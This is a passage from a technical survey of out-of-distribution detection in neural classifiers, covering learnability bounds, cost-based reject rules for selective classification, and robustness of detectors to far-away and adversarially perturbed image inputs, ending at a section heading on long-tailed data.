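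To see why, suppose that an algorithm's average error rate is at most λ for every such pair. Let the ID inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then cut a tiny gap around some number y, move the missing ID probability to the number 3, and let every OOD input be y. If the gap is narrow enough, the sample almost certainly looks the same as before, so the algorithm accepts y about as often as it did without the gap. Accepting y is now an OOD error, so its probability is at most λ/α. The same holds for every y between 0 and 1. The algorithm therefore accepts, on average, at most a share λ/α of the original, evenly spread ID inputs, so its average error rate in the original case is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Since that error rate is also at most λ, it follows that λ ≥ α(1 − α).

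The bound applies to the worst pair of distributions, the one an adversary who knew the algorithm would choose. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that benchmarks involve no such adversary and suggest studying average performance over the allowed pairs instead.

The same construction disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues, who had proposed that the compatibility condition is sufficient whenever the family is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense. The counterexample is the family of detectors that accept every real number except one. Its VC dimension is 1, so it is easy to learn from labelled ID and OOD examples. For each pair in the construction, the detector that rejects only y is perfect, so the compatibility condition holds. Unlike the family in Theorem 5, this one contains the right detector, but a learner cannot find it because no number of ID examples is enough to identify y.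 (The family printed in the paper accepts only the numbers from 0 to 1 except one, so it wrongly rejects the ID inputs at 3. The version here fixes this by accepting all other real numbers.)

### Transformers

*How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2024) extends the results on finite input spaces to transformers, the networks behind most current language models. Its detectors use either the argmax over K+1 outputs or a threshold on a score such as softmax confidence or energy. The main theorem has the same form as Theorem 14: OOD detection is learnable for all pairs with disjoint supports exactly when the input space is finite. Two sufficiently wide layers are enough.

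The result is easy to misread because Zhou and colleagues describe the input space as "the whole dataset" and set its size equal to the number of data points. Every dataset is finite, but their work builds on a theorem by Fang and colleagues that requires the number of possible inputs to be finite, which is a much stronger condition.

They also give a lower bound, (1 − η)^((K+1)^(n+1)), on what they call the probability of learnability for a transformer of limited size. Here η is an approximation error that shrinks as the network grows. With ten classes (K = 10) and n = 3, the exponent is 14,641, and an η of one in a million gives a bound of 0.985. With n = 100, the exponent is about 10^105, so the bound is practically zero unless η is around 10^-105 or smaller. For detectors that threshold a score, the exponent is larger by one, which barely changes the bound, so the bounds are no reason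 to prefer either kind of detector.

Zhou and colleagues use the theory to argue for training on synthetic outliers with a penalty for misclassifying them, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Its condition on the loss only requires that the loss for rejecting an ID input be at least as large as the loss for giving it the wrong class, and its definition of learnability assumes training on ID examples alone. Experiments are needed to determine whether synthetic outliers help.

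## When misclassified inputs must be rejected too, 2021 to 2026

Out-of-distribution detection counts every rejected in-distribution input as a mistake, even one that the network would have misclassified. A clinic would want a doctor to look at both a lesion that the network is about to misread and a picture of something other than a lesion. The system should therefore reject both, but the reject probability covers only out-of-distribution inputs.

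### A rule with three costs

Let m be the largest class probability given that input x is in-distribution. (This is the c(x) in the formulas for s2 and s3. Here c is a cost, and m is not the margin m(x).) Suppose that a wrong class for an ID input costs a, an accepted outlier costs b and a rejected ID input costs c. Correct answers and rejected outliers cost nothing. With p(o|x) = 1 − p(i|x), accepting x and answering with the most probable class has the expected cost

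p(i|x)·a·(1 − m) + p(o|x)·b

Rejecting x costs p(i|x)·c on average. Dividing both by p(i|x) shows that the system should accept when

a(1 − m) + b·p(o|x)/p(i|x) ≤ c

The table applies this rule to three inputs with a = b = 1 and c = 0.3.

| Input | Probability of being in-distribution | m | a(1 − m) | b·p(o)/p(i) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 | reject |
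| Q | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | accept |
| R | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | reject |

P is more likely to be in-distribution than Q, so any threshold on p(i|x) that accepts Q also accepts P. A threshold on m fails in the same way with Q and R. The rule is equivalent to a threshold on m that rises as the input becomes more likely to be an outlier. If the input is certainly in-distribution, the threshold is 0.7, as under Chow's rule. It rises to 0.81 when p(i|x) is 0.9 and to 0.95 when p(i|x) is 0.8. When p(i|x) is below 0.77, the system rejects the input whatever the value of m.

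A network with a reject label provides both quantities, since m is the largest known-class probability, p_k, divided by 1 − p_(K+1). In terms of these two outputs, the system should accept when

a·p_k ≥ (a − c) + (b + c − a)·p_(K+1)

With the costs in the table, this condition becomes p_k ≥ 0.7 + 0.3·p_(K+1). Q meets it, with a p_k of 0.792 against a required minimum of 0.76. For P, p_k is only 0.54, which is below the required 0.73.

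Several familiar rules are special cases. If misclassification carries no penalty (a = 0), the class probabilities don't matter and the system rejects when p_(K+1) exceeds c/(b + c). If accepting outliers carries no penalty (b = 0), only m matters, which gives Chow's rule. If wrongly rejecting an ID input is penalized as much as either other mistake (a = b = c), the system accepts when p_k ≥ p_(K+1), so the argmax rule is best, but few applications penalize all three mistakes equally.

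The score s2 requires the slightly different assumption that every rejection costs d, even when the input is an outlier. This could be because someone has to look at each rejected picture. If both kinds of error cost 1, accepting x costs 1 − p(i|x)·m on average, so the system should accept x when s2 = p(i|x)·m is at least 1 − d. The two assumptions can lead to different decisions. With c = 0.3, the three-cost rule rejects an input with p(i|x) = 0.75 and m = 1 but accepts one with p(i|x) = 0.95 and m = 0.76, although the first has the higher s2 (0.75 against 0.72).

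The odds p(o|x)/p(i|x) also depend on how common outliers are in deployment. If outliers made up half of the training inputs but make up only a tenth of the inputs in deployment, the system should divide the odds by nine. The sum for R then falls from 0.67 to 0.07, so the system should accept R.

### Detectors that improve by accepting errors

Xia and Bouganis (2022) gave the problem of rejecting both misclassified and OOD inputs its usual name, selective classification with OOD data, often shortened to SCOD, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They credit the idea to Kim, Koo and Hwang, who called it unknown detection in 2021. Selective classification is the older problem of choosing which ID inputs to answer.

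They trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and compared scores that need no outliers. They treated correctly classified ID inputs as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of misclassified or OOD inputs that the network accepts when it accepts 95% of the ID inputs it classifies correctly. The table gives averages over five training runs of one network design, which misclassified 19% of ID images. The last column averages results over nine OOD test sets.

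| Score | FPR95, misclassified ID | FPR95, OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.13% | 43.25% |
| Softmax entropy | 54.05% | 38.24% |
| Energy score | 69.79% | 35.32% |
| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.01% | 30.05% |

The energy score rejects more OOD inputs than softmax confidence does but accepts many more inputs that the network misclassifies. This happens because an ambiguous image can have a higher energy score than a clear one. For example, an ambiguous image with the logits 12, 12 and 0 has an energy score of 12.7 and a softmax confidence of 0.5, while a clear one with the logits 10, 0 and 0 has an energy score of 10.0 and a confidence above 0.999.

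Xia and Bouganis argue that much of the energy score's advantage in ordinary OOD detection comes from scoring misclassified ID inputs more like correct ones. This fits their results on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, where energy barely helped to separate OOD inputs from correct predictions, lowering FPR95 from 33.21% to 31.70%. It does not fit all their test sets, since FPR95 fell from 30.28% to 5.00% on images of colorectal tissue and rose from 59.74% to 68.70% on classes close to the known ones.

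Their own method, SIRC, starts with a softmax score S_1 and adjusts it with a second score S_2 that depends on the features:

−(S_1^max − S_1) × (1 + exp(−(S_2 − t)/σ))

S_1^max is the highest value that S_1 can take, σ is the standard deviation of S_2 on ID data, and t is three standard deviations below the mean of S_2. In the best version, S_2 is minus the residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. ViM also uses this residual. For an input with an average S_2, the second factor is 1.05, so the result depends almost entirely on the softmax score. When S_2 is six standard deviations below its mean, the factor is 21, which turns a small doubt about the class into a large one.

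SIRC multiplies the softmax score's distance from its maximum by a factor based on the input's features. An outlier with a softmax confidence of exactly 1 has a distance of zero, so it gets the best possible score however strange its features are. The cost rule adds the two terms instead, so it would reject R, for example, despite its perfect confidence.

The best score also depended on the mix of inputs and the penalties for errors. Softmax confidence did best when misclassified ID inputs accounted for most of the total penalty, but other scores did better as OOD inputs became more common or carried larger penalties.

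Li and colleagues criticize OOD detection in general, arguing that scores based on uncertainty confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones and that outlier exposure does not remove the confusion. Xia and Bouganis in effect reply that the confusion may be harmless if the system rejects both. This holds when both kinds of input go to the same person for the same check, but not when an unfamiliar input should be handled differently, such as by adding a new class.

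### Building the rule from estimates

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derived the optimal rule in the form above, but with the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density in place of the odds. This makes the share of outliers part of the costs. A plug-in estimator puts estimates of m and the density ratio into this formula.

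They also prove that softmax confidence can fail completely. Suppose there are ten known classes and one unknown class. One input has a probability of 0.099 of belonging to each known class and 0.01 of belonging to the unknown class. Another has a probability of 0.001 for each known class and 0.99 for the unknown class. Softmax confidence is 0.1 for both inputs, so no threshold can separate them.

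In a related lemma, the best rule rejects an input when its softmax confidence is above a threshold, the opposite of normal practice. But the threshold is different for each input and contains the same largest class probability, which cancels out, so the rule rejects an input when the unknown class is probable enough. The lemma therefore does not show that high confidence is a sign of an outlier.

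One of their losses builds the cost rule into a single reject label. With a = 1, it adds up three terms:

- the usual loss on each ID input with its correct class
- the loss on the same ID input with the reject label, at weight 1 − c
- the loss on each outlier with the reject label, at weight b

At an input x, the ideal output for the best class is then proportional to p(i|x)·m, and the ideal reject output to (1 − c)·p(i|x) + b·p(o|x). The reject output is larger exactly when the cost rule rejects, so the network can decide whether to reject by taking the argmax of its outputs.

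With b = 1 and c = 0.3, P gets 0.33 for its best class and 0.45 for rejection, while Q gets 0.51 and 0.49. The argmax correctly rejects P and accepts Q. But Q has the higher reject output, so any threshold on that output alone that separates the two would reject Q and accept P. With this loss, the reject output no longer estimates the probability that an input is an outlier, and it means little without the class outputs.

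Setting b = 0 gives Mozannar and Sontag's loss for classifiers that may abstain. Setting b = c = 1 removes the second term and gives the loss of the deep abstaining classifier. (The paper's appendix has c = 0 for this case, which would leave the second term at full weight.)

Narasimhan and colleagues tested the approach with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, web images as the training outliers and equal numbers of ID and OOD test inputs. The penalty for accepting an OOD input was three times the penalty for misclassifying an ID input. The table gives the area under the curve of average penalty per accepted input against the share of inputs rejected, so lower is better. The table's average covers five OOD test sets, including the three shown. The plug-in rules without training outliers used either the residual or the summed absolute values of the features as a stand-in for the density ratio.

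| Method | Trained on outliers | Average | SVHN | LSUN, resized | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | no | 0.344 | 0.318 | 0.392 | 0.350 |
| Energy score | no | 0.319 | 0.285 | 0.364 | 0.328 |
| SIRC (residual) | no | 0.327 | 0.270 | 0.387 | 0.355 |
| Plug-in rule (feature size) | no | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Plug-in rule (residual) | no | 0.301 | 0.204 | 0.296 | 0.461 |
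| Outlier exposure | yes | 0.268 | 0.312 | 0.204 | 0.259 |
| Reject label | yes | 0.265 | 0.287 | 0.212 | 0.257 |
| Shared discriminator | yes | 0.267 | 0.294 | 0.211 | 0.258 |
| Plug-in rule (learned ratio) | yes | 0.255 | 0.289 | 0.187 | 0.249 |

The reject label here was trained with the ordinary loss, and inputs were rejected using the margin between the reject logit and the largest class logit, so the rejection score already used class information. Replacing this kind of margin with the cost rule helps only a little. The last two rows share the same training loss, and their averages differ by 0.012. Part of that gain may come from a correction for the ID images that made up 10% of the outlier set.

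Small differences in this table may also be noise. When OpenImages replaced the first set of outliers, the figure for softmax confidence on resized LSUN fell from 0.392 to 0.291, even though softmax confidence doesn't use outliers. The three decimal places therefore make the comparison between separately trained networks look much more certain than it is.

Although the plug-in rule's formula is optimal, its results on ImageNet without training outliers depended heavily on how it estimated the density ratio. Using the residual as the estimate, it beat all the other scores on five of eight test sets, and lowered the figure for photographs of faces from 0.241 with softmax confidence to 0.145. It did worse than softmax confidence on all eight when it used feature size instead.

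### Learning the ratio from unlabelled inputs

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, reached the same kind of rule from a different requirement. The system must accept a minimum share T of ID inputs, and within that limit it minimises a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted ID inputs and the share of OOD inputs accepted. If α is the weight on OOD inputs, the best outlier score is

(1 − m) + (α·T/(1 − α)) × (OOD density / ID density)

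With α = 0.5 and T = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9. The formula does not include the proportion of OOD inputs in deployment, which is usually unknown. They also extended the impossibility result of Fang and colleagues. If the system can choose between at least two ways of selecting inputs, no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal one from ID data alone for every pair of distributions.

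Their method, POSCOD, therefore uses unlabelled inputs collected while the classifier is running, a mixture of ID and OOD. It trains a second model on the classifier's features to tell the original ID data from this mixture. If the two sets are equally large and half the mixture is ID, even a typical ID input is half as common in the mixture as in the ID data. The model should then never give "ID data" a probability above 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. An ordinary sigmoid can exceed this limit, so POSCOD adds an upper limit to the sigmoid and learns its value, which can also be used to work out how much of the mixture is OOD.

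The table shows results averaged over five OOD test sets for an ImageNet classifier. Each figure is the area under the weighted-cost curve, in percent, so lower is better. The columns differ in how Franc and colleagues estimated the density ratio.

| Rule | Clean OOD examples | Mixture, corrected sigmoid | Mixture, ordinary sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio alone | 13.03 | 14.49 | 13.10 |
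| SIRC, default settings | 9.93 | 11.04 | 7.61 |
| Sum of both terms | 6.07 | 5.77 | 6.76 |

The first row is the best direct evidence that one coordinate is not enough. An ideal reject probability ranks inputs exactly as the density ratio does, and here the estimate of that ratio came from clean examples of the same OOD source as the test inputs. The estimate still did slightly worse than softmax confidence alone, which scored 12.72. Combining the two halved the score (lower is better).

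The advantage over SIRC is less clear. When Franc and colleagues tuned both rules on the test data, SIRC averaged 6.33 and the sum averaged 5.33, so most of SIRC's deficit came from its default settings rather than from multiplying. POSCOD also had an advantage over published detectors, because the unlabelled mixture contained inputs from the OOD source used in the test. A system that records its own inputs may have the same advantage, but only after the new kind of input starts arriving.

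How to evaluate these methods remains unsettled. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues that current metrics largely judge misclassified and OOD inputs separately, and it criticizes the evaluation of SIRC for this too. The criticism of SIRC is only partly fair, since Xia and Bouganis also calculated the average cost on mixtures of the two.

### Deep Gamblers and softmax confidence

An extra output can also serve selective classification alone, without any outliers in training. *Deep Gamblers* (2019) treats the K probabilities as bets on the classes and the extra output as money kept in reserve. A bet on the correct class pays o times the stake. The loss is

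−log(p_y + p_(K+1)/o)

If o is 1.5 and the network puts everything in reserve, the loss is log 1.5, or 0.41, whichever class is correct. On a hard input, this is better than betting on the wrong class. At test time, the network rejects the inputs with the largest reserve.

In an ideal network, this output ranks inputs no better than the class probabilities do. For o between 1 and 2, the best reserve works out to (1 − m)·o/(o − 1), capped at 1. With o = 1.5, the reserve is 0.3 when m is 0.9, 0.6 when m is 0.8, and 1 when m is two thirds or less. The reserve therefore ranks inputs as softmax confidence does, except for ties among those it rejects outright. Any improvement in practice must come from how the loss trains a real network.

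Published results could not show whether the loss improved the selection or the classifier. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) collected these error rates on CIFAR-10:

| Share of inputs answered | Deep Gamblers | SelectiveNet | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.12% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 95% | 3.49% | 4.16% | 4.55% |
| 90% | 2.19% | 2.43% | 2.89% |

SelectiveNet has a separate output for selection. Deep Gamblers has the lowest error rate at every coverage level, but it also makes fewer errors when it answers every input, and its lead over softmax confidence is hardly larger at 90% coverage than at 100%.

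Feng and colleagues addressed this confusion in 2023 by separating training from selection. They took networks trained by such methods and selected inputs by the classification scores instead of the added output. This improved results at every level of coverage and on every dataset they tried, without extra computation. They concluded that the added outputs helped train better classifiers but were not the best way to select inputs. They also proposed an entropy-based training penalty, which improved selection further.

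Their finding concerns errors on the known classes, and it supports using the class probabilities rather than another learned output for the first term of the cost rule. It does not show that a reject label trained on outliers should be ignored, because that label carries information about the density ratio that the class probabilities lack. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) still presents the abstention probability as Deep Gamblers' selection score.

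*Know When to Abstain* (2025) proves that softmax confidence, m, is the optimal score for selective classification under certain assumptions. The gap between the two largest logits is also optimal if the other classes have almost no probability, because the gap is then approximately log(m/(1 − m)), which always rises with m.

The scores can disagree when more than two classes matter. *Selective Classification under Distribution Shifts* criticises softmax scores because their ranking can change with the scale of the logits. For example, the logits 2, 1 and −10 give a confidence of 0.73, and 2, 0.8 and 0.8 give 0.62. Multiplying all the logits by five reverses the order, to 0.993 and 0.995. The gaps between the two largest logits start at 1 and 1.2 and become 5 and 6, so their order stays the same.

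### An added label or a separate rejector

Whether softmax confidence is optimal depends on how good the class probabilities are. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) cites an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. A limited classifier may be confident in a region where it is often wrong, and a separately trained rejector can learn to reject inputs from that region.

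An added label can do this too, but it may need a more complicated function, as in the disc example from Mao and colleagues.

Including outliers creates a similar difficulty. Suppose each class logit is the logarithm of that class's probability given that x is in-distribution. For a = 1, the argmax reproduces the cost rule if the reject logit is

log(1 − c + b·p(o|x)/p(i|x))

This logit is not a linear function of the features, even if the discriminator's log-odds are. With c = 0.3, it levels off at log 0.7, or −0.36, for inputs that are clearly in-distribution, and rises almost linearly with the log-odds of being an outlier when those log-odds are high. A network with a linear last layer can match this curve only if its earlier layers produce the bend.

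A network with the costs built into its loss would need retraining if the costs changed. A separate discriminator output avoids this, as does a reject label trained with the ordinary (K+1)-class loss, because the system can apply the cost rule after training. A user who decides that accepted outliers are twice as bad as before only has to double b in the formula.

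## Attacked inputs and inputs far from the data, 2019 to 2026

The cost rule works only if the reject probability is a good estimate, and training gives no reason to expect a good estimate for inputs unlike both the ID data and the training outliers. Two such cases that researchers have studied closely are inputs very far from all training data and outliers altered slightly to make the detector accept them.

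### Far along a straight line

Vernekar and colleagues defended the reject label by pointing out that an ordinary ReLU classifier grows ever more confident far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in nearly every direction. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and its logits are linear within each. A ray can't return to a convex region after leaving it, so it eventually stays in one region.

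The theorem is about K classes, but the argument also works for K+1 outputs. Multiply an input x by a number β. Once β is large enough, logit k equals a_k·β + b_k, and the reject probability is

p_(K+1) = 1 / (1 + sum over the K classes of exp((a_k − a_(K+1))·β + b_k − b_(K+1)))

If the reject logit has the steepest slope, every exponential goes to zero and the reject probability goes to 1. If some class's logit has a steeper slope, its exponential grows without limit and the reject probability goes to 0. Training constrains the logits only near the training data, so it doesn't determine which of these happens.

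For example, suppose the cat logit is 3β − 20, the dog logit is 2β − 20 and the reject logit is 2.5β. At β = 10, where training may have included outliers, the reject logit leads by 15 and the network rejects the input. At β = 50, the cat logit leads by 5 and the reject probability is 0.007.

Hein and colleagues write that a reject option will not help with inputs far from the training data. They are right about rules that threshold the class probabilities, but a trained reject label can help because it can score higher than every class. The energy score has the same weakness as the probability thresholds. As an input moves away from the data, its energy score eventually grows at the same rate as the fastest-growing class logit. If that rate is positive, the input looks more and more in-distribution.

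In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) tested a reject label on noise images multiplied by 10,000. With ID as the positive class, a CIFAR-10 network with the label had an FPR95 of 20.0 ± 20.0% over five training runs. That is exactly the mean and standard error that would result if one run accepted every such image and the other four accepted none. For inputs 10,000 units away in a random direction, the FPR95 was 40.0 ± 24.5%, which fits two failures in five runs. Whether the label works far from the data therefore seems to depend largely on chance in training. Outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning both had an FPR95 of 100% on the scaled noise.

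Their remedy, PreLoad, computes the reject logit from the squares of the network's features, with positive weights. The class logits grow at most in proportion to the features, so the reject logit eventually overtakes them. The proof needs at least one feature to keep growing along the ray. PreLoad's FPR95 was 0% on both kinds of far input for all five datasets. On six other test sets, with normal pixel values, it averaged 6.0% for CIFAR-10, against 5.7% for the ordinary reject label, so the guarantee cost almost nothing. (The equivalence between a reject label and a K-output energy network doesn't hold here, since it requires a linear last layer.)

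The guarantee doesn't include a distance at which it takes effect. If a class logit grows as 3β and the reject logit as 0.01β², the class logit stays larger until β reaches 300. Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input, keeps the logits bounded and so prevents any probability from getting arbitrarily close to 1, though it could still be 0.99. Pixel values are also bounded, so for images, inputs closer to the data are the more pressing problem.

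### Mining hard outliers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network fail. The usual limit is a maximum change ε per pixel, often 0.01 or 8/255 (about 0.03) on a scale from 0 to 1. In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) found that perturbing OOD images this way raised the FPR95 (with ID as the positive class) of a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure from 3.66% to 99.94%.

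Chen and colleagues trained a (K+1)-class network with the usual loss but chose the outliers differently. Before each pass over the ID data, they drew 400,000 pictures from Tiny Images and sorted them by the current network's reject probability, lowest first. They skipped a share q of the list and trained on the next 100,000. Most random outliers are easy to reject and do little to improve the boundary, but the hardest may be ID images, because the CIFAR pictures also come from Tiny Images. They therefore skipped the first 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and the first 200,000 for CIFAR-100. When the known classes were house numbers, skipping none worked best.

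The NTOM version uses these outliers unchanged. ATOM also perturbs half of the outliers in each batch to lower their reject probability, and trains the network to reject them. The table gives average FPR95 over six OOD test sets. For the corrupted inputs, Chen and colleagues made 75 blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded copies of each OOD image and kept the one that looked most in-distribution.

| Known classes | Training | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
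|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random outliers, perturbed | 2.65% | 42.28% | 44.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | NTOM | 1.87% | 30.58% | 99.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.69% | 25.26% | 20.55% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random outliers, perturbed | 51.50% | 99.70% | 70.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | NTOM | 36.94% | 98.17% | 99.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.30% | 93.15% | 38.72% |

Mining helps on clean inputs, especially for CIFAR-100, but gives no protection against perturbations on its own.

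Chen and colleagues also prove that mining reduces the number of ID examples needed in a simple model where the ID data form a round cloud in d dimensions. In their example with d = 10,000, the number falls from around 1,000 to around 100, ignoring constants. But their general bound on the number of outliers grows exponentially and exceeds 10^43 in the same example. Far fewer are enough if the hard outliers surround the ID data evenly.

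A stronger test found much lower robustness than first reported. Chen and colleagues reported average AUROCs on perturbed outliers of 88.9% for CIFAR-10 and 88.0% for CIFAR-100. Meinke and colleagues tested the released networks with perturbations only a third as large, and AUROC was between 8.6% and 40.0% on four test sets for CIFAR-10, and between 0.2% and 15.0% for CIFAR-100. Training on perturbed outliers tends to flatten a network's output around them, so a search that follows the slope can stall even when a harmful perturbation exists. Meinke and colleagues therefore combined several search methods with many starting points.

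They also retrained ATOM. On CIFAR-100, one network kept an AUROC of at least 50.3% on all four perturbed test sets, but it classified only 68.3% of ID images correctly, compared with 77.4% after ordinary training. Other runs produced almost no robustness.

### Why one output is easier to certify

A certificate rules out harmful perturbations, which a failed attack cannot do, by proving a limit on the score for every input within ε of a given one. Interval bound propagation computes such a limit layer by layer. If one unit lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, then twice the first minus three times the second lies between −0.1 and 0.9, and after a ReLU between 0 and 0.9. The intervals always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the two units may never reach their extremes on the same input, and the excess width grows with depth.

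Certifying a binary discriminator requires only an upper bound on one output. The reject probability depends on the difference between each of the K class logits and the reject logit, so certifying it requires bounds on K differences. Adding these bounds gives a pessimistic result because the worst perturbation may differ between classes. Bounding the softmax confidence of a K-class network involves the differences between all ordered pairs of classes, of which there are 90 for ten classes and 9,900 for a hundred.

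*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) used this last approach and reported almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But the whole classifier had to be shallow to keep the intervals tight. Meinke and colleagues measured about 90% accuracy for the paper's released networks, compared with 95% for a standard deep network. When they tried the method on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

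### A certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke and colleagues' own system, ProoD, certifies only a small five-layer discriminator and leaves the classifier free to be as deep as it likes. The discriminator trains on ordinary ID images and on the certified worst case around each outlier. The classifier then trains with outlier exposure on the joint prediction

p(k|x) = p(i|x)·p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

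while the discriminator stays fixed. The largest of these probabilities is the score s3 from the comparison by Bitterwolf and colleagues. Even if a perturbation makes the classifier completely certain of a class, p(k|x,i) is at most 1, so

largest p(k|x) ≤ 1/K + (1 − 1/K) × (certified upper limit on p(i|x))

With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.12, the joint confidence can't exceed 0.21 anywhere within ε.

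The discriminator trains as if half of all inputs were outliers, which makes p(i|x) low and hurts detection on clean inputs. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant to the discriminator's log-odds before training the classifier. The constant is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100. Adding 3 is equivalent to assuming that ID inputs are 20 times as common as outliers. For CIFAR-10, it raises the limit on p(i|x) from 0.12 to 0.73 and the limit on confidence from 0.21 to 0.76.

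In the table, the first figure in each pair is AUROC on clean inputs. The second is the guaranteed AUROC, a proven lower bound when each pixel of every OOD input may change by up to 0.01 and the ID inputs stay clean. The training outliers came from OpenImages.

| Known classes | Method | Accuracy | Other CIFAR dataset | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 94.91% | 91.1% / 0% | 97.3% / 0% |
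| CIFAR-10 | Discriminator alone | – | 62.9% / 57.1% | 72.6% / 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 94.99% | 89.8% / 46.1% | 98.3% / 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 77.25% | 77.4% / 0% | 92.3% / 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Discriminator alone | – | 56.1% / 52.1% | 61.0% / 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 77.16% | 76.6% / 17.3% | 91.5% / 19.7% |

In these tests, the method did not meaningfully change accuracy and lowered clean AUROC by at most 1.3 points. The guarantees are also close to the actual worst case, since the strongest attacks brought performance to within 1.4 points of them on the test sets in the main comparison. One can also attach the discriminator to a trained classifier without retraining it, which lowers the guarantee for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 only from 46.1% to 44.7%.

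But ProoD's guarantees are weak. A detector that gave every input the same score would have a guaranteed AUROC of 50%, with ties counting half, and ProoD's guarantee is below that in three of the four cases. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, its certified FPR95 is 99.9% or 100% on every CIFAR test set in the main comparison, so the certificate is of little use to a builder who needs a fixed threshold. ProoD's achievement is to combine good detection on clean inputs with some provable resistance to attack, whereas the detection performance of outlier exposure drops to nearly zero on attacked inputs.

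The discriminator also prevents high confidence on inputs far from the data. Training keeps the weights in its last layer negative, and the ReLU features they multiply are never negative. If any feature grows along a ray, the log-odds that the input is in-distribution fall without limit, so p(i|x) goes to 0 and every class probability goes to 1/K. Meinke and colleagues searched for directions in which this would fail, but p(i|x) fell towards 0 in all 100 directions the search produced.

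In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) removed the restriction to particular architectures. Their certificates need no extra training and hold for perturbations with a limited overall size, instead of a limited change per pixel.

### Perturbed ID inputs

ATOM and ProoD protect only against changes to OOD inputs. An attacker could also alter an ID input so that the system rejects it. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) trained several methods on CIFAR-10 under one protocol and tested both kinds of change, with ε = 8/255. The table gives AUROC averaged over its six OOD test sets.

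| Method | Clean | ID perturbed | OOD perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 96.6% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 96.7% | 9.5% | 64.6% | 0.5% |
| ATD | 88.0% | 66.1% | 72.3% | 48.9% |
| HALO | 91.1% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 61.8% |

ATD trains a discriminator on the features of a robust classifier. HALO has K outputs and trains on both perturbed ID images and perturbed outliers. In a small two-dimensional example, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that training on one kind of perturbation gave no protection against the other. ATOM therefore probably collapsed on perturbed ID inputs because of what it trained on, so the collapse is not evidence against the reject label itself. ATOM's 64.6% may also be too high, because the test used only one search method, of a kind that had previously overestimated ATOM's performance.

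Researchers disagree about whether a system should accept perturbed ID inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that rejecting them causes unnecessary alarms. Meinke and colleagues argue that some perturbed images are so atypical that they should count as OOD. If the perturbation would cause a misclassification, rejecting the image is useful whether it counts as ID or OOD.

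Detectors that leave the network unchanged are just as fragile. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) perturbed OOD inputs by up to 8/255 to raise their scores on CIFAR-10 networks. AUROC fell to 3.8% for softmax confidence and 3.2% for the energy score. Their method, ROSS, scores 25 noisy copies of each input and takes the median, adding a bonus for high scores that vary little between copies. With ROSS, the energy score's AUROC rose to 51.2% for perturbations of 8/255, which is about chance, and was 80.6% for perturbations of 2/255. More noise makes the method more robust but worsens detection on clean inputs. The perturbations in these comparisons targeted the original score, not the smoothed one, so an attacker who knew about the smoothing might do better.

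A detector can stay within its certified limit on wrongly rejected ID inputs and still miss most outliers. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a detector with such a limit that updates itself with the inputs it receives. Moving each outlier a quarter of the way towards its nearest ID example in feature space cut the share of outliers detected from 61.5% to 21.6%. Moving them three quarters of the way cut it to 0.4%, though outliers moved that far have features much like those of real ID inputs. Throughout, the detector wrongly rejected only about 5% of ID inputs on average, as certified.

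## Tests on harder data and larger models, 2023 to 2026

Most tests of the reject label used the same number of training images for every known class. A hospital archive is more likely to hold thousands of pictures of common skin lesions and a few dozen of rare ones. Long-tailed datasets such as CIFAR-10-LT have this kind of imbalance. CIFAR-10-LT keeps all 5,000 training images of one CIFAR-10 class, 2,997 of the next, and so on down to 50 of the last, while its test set has equal numbers of each.

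### Rare classes that look like outliers

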